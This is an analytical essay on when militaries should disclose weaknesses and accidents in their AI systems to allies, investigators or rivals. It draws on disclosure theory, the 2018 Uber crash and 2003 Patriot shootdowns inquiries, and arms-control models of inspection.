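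Swire concluded that disclosure in military settings tends to help attackers rather than defenders. An army knows who its defenders are, so it can inform them privately and order them to make repairs. A software company with millions of unknown users can't do this, so it may have to warn everyone, including attackers.

This reasoning weakens when an army gets its AI from outside. If five allied forces and a hundred companies use the same pretrained model, no single commander can order all of them to repair it, and the person best able to find the fault may work for none of them. The situation is then closer to Swire's information-sharing case, or even his open-source case. A detector that an army trains on its own footage and runs only on its own drones fits his military case much better.

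Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, add that the case for disclosing a flaw also depends on whether a good repair exists. Software engineers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. This is a good reason to disclose software flaws once the maker has had time to fix them. By contrast, a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace all the locks in the system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

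"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing research helps security less in AI than in computer security. But it mainly considers misuse of AI, such as imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. That fraud exploits people's habit of trusting a voice, which a society can't easily give up, whereas a military can retrain a detector once its weakness is known. The paper's framework therefore applies to military AI better than its conclusion does.

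Retraining is still a worse remedy than a software patch, for the reasons Puscas gives. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, add that retraining may not be feasible, and they expect some organisations to keep using models with known weaknesses. Disclosing such a weakness would help attackers for as long as the model stayed in use, but it might also lead the organisation's own operators to rely on the model less.

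Shevlane and Dafoe also say that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. A major power might have worked out the border detector's weaknesses already, and a small militia might have no use for its weights. A state or armed group between those extremes could gain a lot. An owner that thinks only about its main rival may therefore underestimate the harm of publishing. Who benefits also depends on what is published, since even the militia could use the news that the drones can't see at night.

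### Secrecy as delay

Defenders of secrecy can reply that even temporary secrecy is worth having if it makes the opponent spend more and find the weakness later. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* supports this with data on software flaws. When a flaw became public through full disclosure rather than a more limited process, attacks spread faster and reached more of their potential targets, and the first attack was likely to come sooner.

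Kerckhoffs had met this argument among French officers. They said that an order in wartime mattered for only three or four hours, so a cipher that took that long to break was good enough. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy had worked out the key, it could immediately read every later message in that key. The army could change keys in theory, but he doubted that it would do so reliably during a long campaign.

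His second point applies to a vehicle detector, because an opponent that finds one working pattern can paint it on every truck. The value of the delay depends on how often the owner retrains the detector. Suppose the owner retrains it every 30 days and each new version defeats the old patterns. An opponent that needs 40 days to find a pattern never gets to use one. If a disclosure cuts the search to 10 days, its trucks are hidden for 20 days out of every 30. But if an opponent needs only five days, a disclosure that saves three of them raises the hidden period from 25 days to 28. This calculation overstates the value of secrecy, because patterns often keep working after retraining.

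AI may be shortening the delay. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published image defences without human help, given each defence's paper and code. In the first version, released in March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the defences taken from real research code. In the final version, later that year, a group of agents together broke 37%. Current models are much stronger, so the share is probably higher now. However, an opponent usually lacks the defence's code.

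An owner can also misjudge the delay. In a reply to Swire, Shostack + Friends Blog argues that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that an owner who guesses too low will make bad decisions. For example, a ministry might believe that its rival needs months to find a weakness it has already found.

### The cost of trusting a secret

The most serious objection to secrecy is that a military confident that opponents don't know about a weakness has less reason to spend money on removing it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) states that hardening a model against attack can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and that the resulting model is usually less accurate. The paper advises most companies against hardening because attacks on them are rare, but a military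 has to expect more attacks.

Their model of the trade-off can be extended to include secrecy. Suppose the border detector misclassifies 5% of ordinary vehicles, and the rival disguises one vehicle in five. Every disguise works if the rival knows how the detector works, but only half work if it doesn't. Hardening the detector would defeat every disguise but raise the error rate on all vehicles by 12 percentage points.

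| Detector | Mistakes if the secret holds | Mistakes if the secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.5% | 24% |
| Hardened | 17% | 17% |

The ordinary detector is the better choice only if the chance of keeping the secret is above about 74%. An owner that believes the chance is 90% will reasonably skip the hardening. If the real chance is 50%, the owner has made a mistake that it won't discover until the secret leaks. The table overstates the benefit of hardening, since no real method makes every disguise useless, but an owner risks this mistake whenever it treats secrecy as a substitute for a stronger system.

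Militaries may well overrate how much secrecy protects them. Swire (2001) argues in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that government agencies have strong incentives to hide more than is good for security, because they face no market competition. Officials may also want to avoid embarrassment, and keeping a bad test report secret can prevent it for years.

A military can reduce this risk without telling its rivals anything. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) recommend that it set up confidential channels for reporting weaknesses and attack its own systems, as Zhang and colleagues proposed. These measures provide some of the outside scrutiny that computer security values, but only if the military funds them and acts on the results. The objection to secrecy is therefore stronger against hiding faults from everyone than against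 hiding them from the enemy. There is no public measurement of whether armed forces test their most secret AI systems less than their other AI systems.

### How long do the secrets last?

A disclosure does less harm if the secret was about to come out anyway. Swire's example of a short-lived secret is a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but anyone who sees or hears about the fall will walk around the pit. A hidden camera can stay secret much longer, because intruders may never learn that it recorded them.

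An attack drone is more like the pit, since the opponent sees which trucks it hits. But the opponent still learns slowly, because a truck may survive thanks to its paint or only because no drone came that way. If drones hit 40% of plain trucks and 20% of painted ones, an army would have to send about 80 of each to be reasonably sure, by the usual statistical standards, that the paint made the difference. The border state's surveillance drone is more like the camera. In peacetime it may fly over a hidden convoy without any visible result, so the rival can't tell whether the disguise worked. A published failure rate could therefore save the rival years of guessing in peacetime, but might save only weeks in wartime.

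Kerckhoffs also warned of capture, which exposes a secret more abruptly. Suppose each flight carries a 1% chance of leaving an intact drone in enemy hands. The chance that the enemy has at least one is 63% after 100 flights and 95% after 300, and a busy unit could fly that many within weeks. Once the enemy has a drone, its cameras are no longer secret. The model may stay secret for longer if the owner has encrypted it or runs it on a computer elsewhere.

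A captured drone doesn't contain the owner's test reports or training footage, which stay in an office. But an opponent that extracts a working model from the drone can run its own tests, perhaps with its own trucks parked under trees. It would then learn much of what the owner's reports contain, and its results might be more useful than the owner's for its own vehicles.

A rival can learn about a military system that uses commercial components without capturing it. The rival can download an open model, or pay to query a commercial one, and study it for as long as it likes. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession", meaning that the attacker would get the knowledge even without the disclosure. Studying the original model doesn't reveal everything about the military's version, because the military's own footage and later training may have changed it.

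They also warn against the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They suggest asking which rule the whole field should follow, because if every organisation uses that excuse, all of them will publish. For an alliance that shares a detector, this means agreeing on a disclosure policy before one member releases details on the assumption that another will.

The harm added by a voluntary disclosure depends on how much the information helps an attacker and how long it would otherwise have stayed secret. If a military names the camera on its drone a week before the enemy captures one of the drones, it loses a week of protection. The same disclosure does much more harm in peacetime, because a rival may not get hold of a drone for years.

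## What accidents could disclosure prevent?

A military that hides its AI failures gives opponents fewer weaknesses to exploit, but other militaries may repeat those failures, and a rival may mistake a failure for an attack. The fourth premise of the argument against disclosure therefore depends on how many accidents disclosure would prevent. It could prevent them in four ways.

| How disclosure could prevent accidents | What the owner must disclose | Who must receive it |
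|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find faults that the owner missed or ignored | Accident data and test results, sometimes with access to the system | Independent investigators, who can work in secret |
| Other militaries avoid repeating a failure | The cause of the accident and the repair | Anyone with a similar system, usually allies |
| A rival stops fearing that the owner is cutting corners, and takes time to test its own systems | Test procedures, with some sign that the owner follows them | The rival |
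| A rival recognises a malfunction instead of taking it for an attack | How the system normally behaves, and a prompt explanation when it doesn't | The rival, perhaps privately |

Disclosure to a rival is necessary only to reassure it about testing or to stop it from misreading a malfunction. Investigators and allies can find faults and share lessons without the rival being told anything. The best evidence also concerns investigators and allies, because accident inquiries leave detailed records.

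### The Uber crash of March 2018

The Uber crash that the RAND team cited as a case of sensors failing together happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates such accidents and publishes its findings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the car's decisions almost second by second.

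According to NTSB data, the car detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her until it hit her. The problem was how the software interpreted the signals from the car's cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object, then used the class and the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

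| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, although she was partly in the car's lane |
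| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software reclassified her at least six times and discarded her earlier positions each time. A program can't calculate speed from a single position. Suppose a woman is 6 metres from the car's lane and walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second. A second later she is 4.5 metres away. A program that stores both positions can predict that she will reach the lane in three seconds, but one that has discarded the first would treat her as a stationary object. Uber's software also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the road.

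By the time the software predicted a collision, it could no longer prevent one within its braking limit. It waited one second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. Then it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

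These findings also describe a way to confuse the car. Someone who could make the software keep reclassifying an object, perhaps with a panel that opened and closed, might stop it from predicting where the object was going. The NTSB also published the number of cameras, the range of the radars and lidar, the braking limit and the one-second delay. Any military would hesitate to publish the same details about an attack drone.

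The findings had lost most of their value to an attacker before they were published. Uber stopped testing the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The company then held an internal review, paid for an outside one and met NTSB investigators, who told it about problems as they found them. When it resumed testing on public roads on December 20, 2018, the software kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allowed for jaywalkers and braked without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the moment of impact and stopped in time.

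The NTSB adopted its report on November 19, 2019, eleven months after Uber's repaired cars had returned to the road. Publication therefore didn't cause the repair, and the fault it revealed to attackers was no longer in Uber's cars. Uber made the repair after private talks and reviews, and after losing permission to test in one state. American law probably made those talks more candid, because it bars people who sue for damages from using the NTSB's report as evidence.

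Uber's software no longer has the weakness, but other developers can still learn from it, because any program that ties an object's history to its class could make the same mistake. *Blind Spot*, an item in an AI newsletter, described the discarded tracks for people who build such systems. This shows that the lesson spread, but not that anyone changed a program because of it. An attacker can also use the lesson against a system that still has the flaw.

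There is firmer evidence that officials learned from the crash. Members of a Pennsylvania task force told the NTSB that the crash and Uber's testing methods had significantly influenced the state's July 2018 guidance. For tests above 25 miles an hour, the guidance asked for a second operator or extra training for a lone operator. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each one for more documents or explanations. A national scheme of voluntary public reports did worse. Only 16 companies had filed a report, although 62 held testing permits in California alone, and the federal road regulator didn't publish an evaluation of the reports. Companies evidently disclosed more to officials who could ask questions and withhold a permit.

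Uber knew enough to prevent the crash. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they routinely met jaywalkers. The company had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. An inspector could have objected to both decisions without publishing anything about the sensors.

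### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that finds targets by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the pilot. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery. Patriot's computer applied rules that people had programmed, so these weren't failures of machine learning. But the system worked largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust it, so the case is a fair guide to accidents with military AI.

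Outsiders began looking for the fault within weeks. In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quoted Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot. Postol suspected that the fault lay in how Patriot interpreted the radio replies that aircraft send to identify themselves as friendly. He pointed out that the Iraqi air force was grounded, so there was no reason to fire at any aircraft. The newspaper thought it unlikely that a broken transponder (the device that sends the reply) could explain three separate cases.

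The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. Patriot's computer received no reply from it and classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A rule against firing at aircraft wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the battery's crew believed they were firing at a missile. Postol had identified the right area of the system but could hardly have found the actual fault without the inquiry's data.

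The inquiry also listed several ways in which the battery had made the mistake more likely:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. It was broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.
- The crew had about a minute to decide. Had they waited, the aircraft's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.
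- Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and not on spotting false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.

Publishing the inquiry's findings also corrected the record. In July 2003, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reported that the Tornado had apparently failed to return through the zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The inquiry found that the crew had followed the published speed and height procedures.

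The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained why even a rare Patriot error mattered. During the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews faced nine enemy missiles. The crews engaged all nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is only one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but on these figures almost one in five of the targets they fired at was friendly. The board concluded that Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

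Both governments published the causes but withheld the technical details. The American board's full report is secret, and its public summary covers the shootdowns in about a page. The British summary criticises the computer's criteria for identifying missiles but doesn't state them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary*, such summaries use non-technical language so that non-specialists can understand them. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, placed copies of the summary in the House of Commons library, and the British inquiry recommended sending its full report to two American boards. An enemy who read the summary would learn that Patriot crews fired quickly and trusted the computer. But to trick the crews into wasting missiles on a decoy, the enemy would still have to work out what the computer classified as a missile.

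The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations, which included checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and changing the Tornado so that a cockpit warning would signal any transponder failure. American progress is less clear. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control and a repair of Mode IV, the encrypted identification system, but its summary records no completed repair.

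Mode IV had already performed badly in many training exercises. The board wrote that it "remains puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" to get a robust fix. Keeping secrets from the enemy hadn't hidden the fault from the people who could have repaired it. Like Uber, the US military didn't act on what it knew, so an internal report evidently isn't enough unless someone has the authority and budget to respond.

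The Tornado inquiry is good evidence that openness between allies is useful. The British and American investigations shared witness statements and data, and the British board said that without this, it could not have gained such an accurate picture of the loss.

### Accidents in 2026

Little is publicly known about recent accidents with military AI, and few of the known cases have an established cause. In April 2026 a prototype of the YFQ-42, a combat drone built by General Atomics, crashed. The company's president, David Alexander, publicly blamed a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Other manufacturers can use that explanation to look for similar faults, while an opponent gains very little from it because the company has presumably replaced or corrected the autopilot. However, it is unclear whether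 the fault involved AI in a way that would matter for other systems.

On July 6, a Russian drone sent against a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, missed the propane tanks that its software had picked out, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples 2026), a campaign newsletter that draws on the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antenna. Only the miss was accidental, so better test procedures might have made the drone hit the tanks instead. The Ukrainians also learned a good deal about the design from the wreck, which fits Kerckhoffs's assumption that an enemy will find out how a system works.

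The deadliest recent case, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during Operation Epic Fury, is the hardest to interpret. A Ukrainian drone developer said it had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). In September, critics told a hearing in Washington that AI could select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These warnings don't establish that AI contributed to the strike. The cause matters for prevention because a faulty model, an outdated target list and a hurried human check need different remedies. Without a published cause, another military using similar software can't tell which of these problems to look for.

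### Does competition shorten testing?

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the main argument for some disclosure to rivals. A state can't easily observe how thoroughly its rival tests a new system. If it fears that the rival will field one first, it may cut its own testing short to keep up. The rival has the same fear, so both may end up with unsafe systems that neither wanted.

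They expect this pressure to be strongest just before and during wars. Their examples include poison gas, which competition may have hurried into use in the First World War, and the jet engines and ballistic missiles that Germany funded in the Second before they were mature. They also point to companies that competed to bring self-driving cars and airliner autopilots to market.

One proposal is for states to publish how they test military AI without revealing what any particular system can do. The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of new weapons. It urges other states to carry out these reviews but keeps its own private.

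A simple calculation shows when disclosure might prevent accidents. Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 2% after full testing and 10% after shortened testing, and that an accident means a loss of 100 units. A state that tests fully also loses 20 units if its rival rushes a system into service first. If q is the chance that the rival is rushing, the expected loss is 2 + 20q with full testing and 10 with shortened testing, so full testing is better when q is below 40%. A state that puts q at 60% will shorten its tests, but it will test fully if the rival's disclosure convinces it that q is 20%.

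In wartime, the loss from falling behind might be 100 units instead of 20. Full testing would then be better only if q were below 8%, and few disclosures could reassure a state that much. If the loss were only 5 units, the state should test fully whatever its rival did, so disclosure would not affect its decision. Openness about procedures is therefore most useful in a tense peace.

Disclosure can also backfire. An honest account of a rushed programme would raise the rival's estimate of q, and a state that announces a year of testing reveals how long its rival has to get ahead. CNAS notes another weakness, that a government can praise strict testing in public and skip it in private.

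Specialists disagree about how much pressure there is to deploy military AI before it is fully tested, at least in the United States. At a panel in March 2021, recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz argued that the US military's restraint in what it had deployed showed that it understood the limits of testing. Scharre thought engineers understood those limits, but that senior leaders' message was mostly to go faster and sort out testing later. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked why the United States didn't simply tell Russia and China that everyone could see these systems weren't ready. Horowitz agreed that admitting the limits wouldn't put the country at a disadvantage. Such a general admission would tell an attacker almost nothing new. But the panel was more than five years ago,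 and a statement that AI isn't ready would be harder to believe now that armies use it in combat.

### The cost of a safer rival

Horowitz and Scharre stress a drawback of openness that is separate from the risk that an opponent will exploit a weakness. If openness teaches other states to test well, their weapons will be more reliable and therefore more effective in a war. This could happen even if the rival learned nothing about the discloser's own systems. The border state might explain how it checks a vehicle detector under trees and in snow, and the rival could use the same method to build a better detector.

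Whether sharing benefits the border state depends largely on how likely war is. Suppose better testing would halve the yearly chance that the rival's system causes a serious accident, from 4% to 2%, and that such an accident would do the border state 100 units of harm. Sharing would then spare the state an average of 2 units of harm a year. If the rival's better weapons would do it an extra 40 units of harm in a war, sharing benefits the state only if the yearly chance of war is below 5%. A state that expects to fight soon may prefer its rival's weapons to be unreliable, unless the unreliability could start the war.

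CNAS suggests limiting the drawbacks of disclosure by sharing only a general account of the testing process, without technical advice. An account too vague to improve a rival's tests won't directly make the rival's systems safer, but it might still reassure the rival enough that it doesn't rush.

### Mistaking a malfunction for an attack

When a soldier fires across a border, the other side has to guess whether anyone ordered it. Horowitz and Scharre point out that an autonomous system makes this harder because it may do something no one intended. If one state's drone strikes a bus full of civilians across the border, the rival state must decide within hours whether the strike was a software error or the start of a war.

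To make that judgement, the rival needs to know how the drone ordinarily behaves, such as where it flies and what would make it fire, and it needs a trusted channel for asking what went wrong. It doesn't need the drone's architecture or test scores. CNAS gives the example of a state announcing that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. Other states could compare the ships' conduct with the announcement without inspecting the code. If a ship then fired unprovoked, the shot would look more like a malfunction.

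An opponent can also learn from the same announcement how close it can come without being fired on. And the announcement would let a dishonest government order an attack and blame the software. Disclosure will help least in a crisis, when it matters most, because a rival that suspects such a lie will give the explanation little weight.

In the Tornado case, openness worked well between governments that already trusted each other. British commanders had no reason to think the Americans had attacked them deliberately, so both sides could treat the shootdown as an accident and exchange evidence. If Patriot had destroyed an aircraft from a hostile neighbour, the same explanation about a silent transponder might have sounded like a cover story. The case is therefore a poor guide to what a rival would believe.

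### How strong is the evidence?

The Uber and Patriot inquiries give fairly strong evidence that independent investigators with access to confidential data can find causes that outsiders miss, and neither inquiry required disclosure to a rival. They also suggest that such findings lead to repairs, though neither case shows how much the inquiry, rather than the deaths, prompted them.

The evidence that disclosure to rivals prevents accidents is mostly reasoning and analogy. Horowitz and Scharre present their measures as preliminary ideas for study, and they give no case of a state testing more carefully after another published its test procedures. The closest parallels are agreements about how forces behave when they meet, which don't require either side to reveal how its weapons work. According to CNAS, American and Chinese forces kept having incidents at sea and in the air after agreements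 in 1998 and 2014. Agreements between India and China didn't prevent fighting on their border in 2020, but both sides mostly kept to a rule against firearms, which probably reduced deaths.

Better evidence may take a long time to gather, because the accidents that disclosure to rivals is meant to prevent are rare. If a pair of rivals has one dangerous incident every 20 years and disclosure halves the rate, they should expect one incident in 40 years instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

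## When do rivals accept exposure in return for safety?

Even with poor evidence, a government has to decide what to tell a rival about its military AI. It can start by comparing two losses. Disclosure is worthwhile if the accident losses it prevents in a year are greater than the extra losses it causes by helping the opponent:

A > N × V × L × R

A is the accident loss avoided. N is the number of attacks the opponent attempts in a year, and V is how much the disclosure raises their success rate. L is the loss from each successful attack, and R is the share of the year that passes before the owner repairs the weakness.

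Suppose the border state finds that its detector mistakes buses for troop carriers at dusk, and that its rival's drones use a detector built on the same public model. If the border state explains the fault, the rival will repair its own detector and avoid one mistaken strike a year on the border state's buses. But the rival will also learn that the border state's drones work badly at dusk, and will move its convoys then.

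Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival sends 100 convoys a year, disclosure raises the share that escape detection by 0.10, and the border state takes a tenth of a year to repair its detector. Disclosure then lets one extra convoy through (100 × 0.10 × 0.1). Suppose it also prevents one mistaken strike. If the border state considers a mistaken strike as bad as three missed convoys, it should disclose, unless the repair would take more than 0.3 years and so let more than three extra convoys through.

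| Time the border state needs for the repair | Extra convoys that escape | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 weeks | 1 | Disclose |
| About 16 weeks | 3 | Either |
| Six months | 5 | Keep the fault secret |
| A year | 10 | Keep the fault secret |

The border state could also repair its detector before telling the rival. If it waits five weeks, the rival's detector stays faulty for a tenth of the year, and the border state loses an average of 0.3 convoys to accidents. If it discloses at once, it loses one convoy to exposure, so it should wait. It should disclose immediately only if it would lose more than 10 convoys to a year of accidents, since it would lose 10 to a full year's exposure. An owner that can't repair the weakness, perhaps because its drones lack a sensor, doesn't have this option.

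Repair speed matters here because the benefit outlasts the repair. If the border state were only warning the rival to keep buses off the road until the detector was fixed, the benefit would end with the repair, as the exposure does, and a slower repair would increase both equally.

The comparison can't be precise, because nobody has measured most of the quantities. If a ministry's estimates of N, V and L are each twice the true figure, its estimate of the loss will be eight times the true loss. But the formula shows which estimates an official who opposes a disclosure should be able to defend.

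### War, peace and who bears the cost

The example assumes that a hidden convoy does the same harm all year. But exploiting a weakness does most of its damage in war, while a mistaken strike can kill people in war or peace. Suppose the chance of war is 5% a year. If the border state repairs a disclosed fault within five weeks, the chance that war starts before the repair is about 0.5%. If the state discloses that its drones have no thermal cameras, and it can't fit them for ten years, the chance that war starts in that time is 40%.

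In a year-long war with 100 convoys, the missing camera would let 10 more through, so the expected loss over the ten years is 4 convoys. Disclosing this weakness would be worthwhile if it prevented just two accidents. But if each missed convoy did ten times as much harm in war as in peace, the disclosure would have to prevent 14 accidents. A government that expects a long peace can therefore justify disclosing even some lasting weaknesses, except in systems it would depend on to avoid defeat.

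Disclosure also exposes only the state that discloses, while its rival and neighbours share the safety. Suppose each disclosure prevents 1.5 units of accident losses for each of the two states but causes the discloser 2 units of losses from exposure. A state that discloses alone loses 0.5. If both disclose, each gains 3 and loses 2, for a net gain of 1. But each would gain more, 1.5, by receiving the other's information and disclosing nothing.

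Reciprocal disclosure could solve this problem if each side could tell whether the other had been honest. A ministry can easily remove the worst results from a test report before handing it over. Checking the report might require access to the drones, the model or the test site, and that access would expose much more than the report did.

### How much can an inspector safely learn?

Arms control involves the same difficulty. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when an agreement would save both sides money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but they consider it incomplete because a state could let in enough inspectors to catch any cheating. But those inspectors would also learn things that could help their own side in a war.

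In their model, one state may secretly build new weapons and another monitors it. The monitoring state can reward the first for keeping to a deal, or respond to cheating by attacking or arming itself. Leaving out the discount they apply to later gains, monitoring deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the surplus, the total the two states save by having a deal. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to build them.

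The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the monitoring state could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it. In the model, a cheating state can lose the reward either because it succeeds in building a new weapon, which becomes known at once, or because inspectors discover an unfinished one.

Suppose an attempt to cheat costs 0.5, has a 20% chance of success and would bring the cheat 10 if it succeeded. Suppose also that the surplus from the deal is 3. The temptation to cheat is then 1.5 (20% of 10, minus 0.5), and the inspectors need at least a 37.5% chance of detecting an attempt. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

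The security requirement sets a maximum level of detection. As inspections reveal more, the monitoring state's prospects in a war improve, until it would do better to break the deal and attack. A deal is possible only if the minimum level of detection is no higher than this maximum. For instance, the minimum might be 37.5%. If each 10 percentage points of detection gave the monitoring state 1 unit of military advantage, and it would break the deal once its advantage exceeded 3, the maximum would be 30% and no deal could work. If the two states redesigned the inspections to reveal half as much about other matters, the maximum would rise to 60%, and any level of detection between 37.5% and 60% would work.

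If inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond compliance, the model predicts that the states could always make a deal, even if the temptation to cheat were strong and the inspections imperfect. Distrust therefore prevents an agreement in this model only when the inspections needed to overcome it would also reveal militarily useful information.

The model also gives a reason not to treat secrecy as proof of guilt. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman explain that a state may refuse inspections even when everyone already knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a war. If a military won't show outsiders its AI test results, they can't tell from the refusal whether it is hiding a bad system or protecting a good one with a few weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

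### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three groups of cases. The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. By 1996 Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Its Special Security Office concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. Inspectors therefore couldn't investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected, while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had also placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

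The second group covers the great powers between the world wars. They agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily spot one under construction. They failed to agree on aircraft and armies, which were harder to count. Factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so limits would have needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", which might lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

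The third group comes from the Cold War. Talks on freezing nuclear missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in the early 1970s, after satellites made it possible to count missiles from above. Missiles on mobile launchers were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to enforce limits on medium-range missiles, then concluded that it couldn't accept them at its own factories. Negotiators solved the problem by narrowing what inspectors could observe. At one Soviet factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

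These are good cases for the theory because documents from the time record officials weighing the danger of inspections. But officials can also use security as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections partly because they decided the military was mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Their view of the danger had changed more than the danger itself. A defence ministry that withholds AI test results may likewise be exaggerating the danger of releasing them.

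In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply the theory to 24 technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need a close look, and if the technology is widely used, inspection exposes many other secrets. They call the combination a "dead zone". Five of the technologies fell in it, including drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe found only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

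Nuclear power shows why both features matter. A plant that makes reactor fuel can look much like one that makes bomb material, so states need inspectors to tell them apart. States accept inspectors partly because touring a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because the difference between a military and a civilian model may be hidden in the software, and access to the software could reveal much about other forces. For example, an inspector who examined the border detector's training footage would also learn where the drones fly and what their cameras can pick out.

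### What changes when the aim is to prevent accidents

Rivals may be able to share safety information even if the prospects for AI arms control are poor. Under arms control, a state gives up weapons it wants, so the other side must be able to catch it cheating. A state that receives a safety method usually has its own reasons to use it. If the border state tells its rival to test detectors at dusk, it benefits when the rival does so and loses almost nothing when the rival doesn't, so it needs almost no inspection.

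That minimum rises again when a state shares a claim rather than a method. If a state announces a year of testing in the hope that its rival will stop rushing, the rival has to believe it. The rival might want to see test sites or records, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. The trade-off should be milder than in arms control, since the rival only needs enough confidence to take its time. In the earlier numerical example, inspections needed a 37.5% chance of catching a cheat but became dangerous above 30%. If a 15% chance were enough to reassure a rival about testing, the states could agree on inspections with any chance between 15% and 30%.

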